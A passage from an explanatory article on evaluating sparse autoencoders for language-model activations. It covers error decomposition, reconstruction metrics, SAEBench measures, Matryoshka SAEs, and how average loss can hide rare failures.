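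*ReSAE* (2026), a preprint with larger models, also found that the two scores can disagree. It removes a linearly predictable part of the activations before training SAEs on the rest. On Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained less of the original variance than ordinary ones but recovered more of the loss when they replaced activations at several layers at once. Replacing several layers is a harder test, because errors at one layer change the activations that reach the next. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that Delisle and Tan's bypass SAEs also did up to 44% less damage than standard ones, although ordinary FVE hardly distinguished the two on Qwen.

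### Two parts of the error

The peer-reviewed results of Engels and colleagues suggest a closer link between the size of an error and its harm. They studied published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and asked how much of an SAE's error a linear map could predict from the activation. They fitted a matrix $B$ and split the error into two parts:

$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(x - \hat{x} - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

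The map, fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on another 97,000, explained 15 to 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the SAE. A simpler linear fit explained 70 to 95% of the variance of the error's squared length across most SAEs. As in the tests on medical text, this suggests that the SAEs missed some structure they could have represented.

The nonlinear part seems harder to remove. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, among SAEs with about 60 active features, the nonlinear part stayed near 12% of the activations' variance as the number of learned directions grew. The total unexplained fraction kept falling, but the fitted curve levels off at about 19%. If that trend continued, adding directions at this sparsity would not raise FVE above about 0.81.

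Engels and colleagues added each part back to the reconstruction, ran the model, and calculated how much of the SAE's damage this undid. The harm from each part was roughly proportional to its size, though there was weak evidence that the linear part did more harm than expected. Squared error is thus a reasonable guide to damage when comparing these two large parts of the error at one layer. It could still mislead for individual directions, because each part probably combines many directions whose different effects average out.

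Engels and colleagues also tried to improve reconstruction without changing the learned directions. An SAE normally computes its weights in one step. They instead used gradient pursuit, which searches for better weights for each activation while using the same number of features. This reduced the unexplained fraction by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that the search mainly corrects easy linear errors, such as weights that are too small. These corrections should lower the model's loss a little, since linear error also does harm, but they barely reduce the nonlinear error, which adding more directions also fails to remove.

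A better search can raise FVE without finding the right features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from known directions so they could check whether an SAE had learned them. The activations had more directions than coordinates, so the directions overlapped and interfered with one another. SAEs that used matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time to reduce the remaining error, exploited this interference to improve reconstruction without learning the true directions.

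### Better reconstruction and more useful features

A reconstruction that preserves the model's loss may still consist of features of little use to a researcher. Only one of the eight measures in SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, tests reconstruction.

| Area | Measures |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered |
| Concept detection | Whether one feature can identify a concept such as a language or profession; whether specific features take over part of the job of a general one |
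| Interpretability | Whether a language model can predict from a feature's description where it will be active |
| Separation of concepts | Four tests of changing or removing one kind of information while leaving the rest intact |

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types, with 4,000 to 65,000 directions, on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. At a given sparsity, SAEs that recovered more of the loss did not reliably do better on the other measures, so this limitation applies to the replacement test as well as to FVE.

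Matryoshka SAEs learn directions in nested groups, from general to specific, and the smaller groups must also reconstruct the activations by themselves. On Gemma-2-2B, they recovered less of the loss than the common TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. But at the sparsity levels researchers usually choose, they were best or near best on five of the eight measures, including most of the tests of how well they separate concepts.

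Training SAEs to be sparse helps explain why. Suppose one feature represents words that start with S and another represents the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but the SAE can reconstruct the word equally well with one fewer active feature by building "starts with S" into the "short" feature and switching the general feature off for that word. Anyone relying on the "starts with S" feature would then find that it failed on "short" for no obvious reason. For most types of SAE, larger versions recovered more of the loss but had more of this problem, while in Matryoshka SAEs the problem got only slightly worse with size.

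On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage on a test that removes a misleading cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions. Karvonen and colleagues think small models may represent such concepts too weakly for the tests to work. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Chanin found that several benchmark scores were noisy or didn't track how well SAEs had recovered known features.

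Karvonen and colleagues also checked whether SAEs could score well on a model that had learned nothing. They trained one set of SAEs on layer 10 of Pythia-1B and another on the same layer of a randomly initialised copy. Loss recovered isn't meaningful for the random copy, because it can't predict text. Instead, they used KL divergence to measure how much zeroing the activations changed the model's output, and how much of that change each reconstruction avoided.

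The SAEs for the trained model did better on this score and much better at detecting concepts. But their features were only slightly easier to describe than those of the random model's SAEs, and both sets were far easier to describe than individual coordinates of the activations. Describable features are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. The random model's SAEs scored higher on one test of separating concepts, but Karvonen and colleagues caution against giving this result much weight, because the test measures changes in the accuracy of classifiers that were much less accurate on the random model to begin with.

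### What an average loss can hide

The result of a replacement test depends on the text used. SAEBench uses 3,200 passages of 128 tokens each from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. A reconstruction could pass this test and still seriously damage the model's performance on computer code or medical records. It could also lose information the model needs to use a name from several pages earlier, and the test would miss this because its passages are too short.

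Even when the evaluation text tests the affected capability, the average loss can hide a large failure on a few tokens. Suppose a capability matters for one token in 10,000, and the reconstruction raises the loss on those tokens by 5. The correct token becomes about 150 times less likely there, so the capability is practically gone, but the average loss rises by only 0.0005. In the earlier example, loss recovered against the mean would fall from 92.5% to 92.49%, and about 41 tokens in the SAEBench sample would be affected.

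Researchers who care about a particular capability should therefore measure the loss separately on text that requires it, or have the model perform the task with the reconstruction in place. Joseph Bloom and Evan Anders used the second method in 2024 with standard language benchmarks. The NLA auditing tests that check whether descriptions reveal a secret word or a planned solution serve a similar purpose, though they test the text and not the reconstructed activation.
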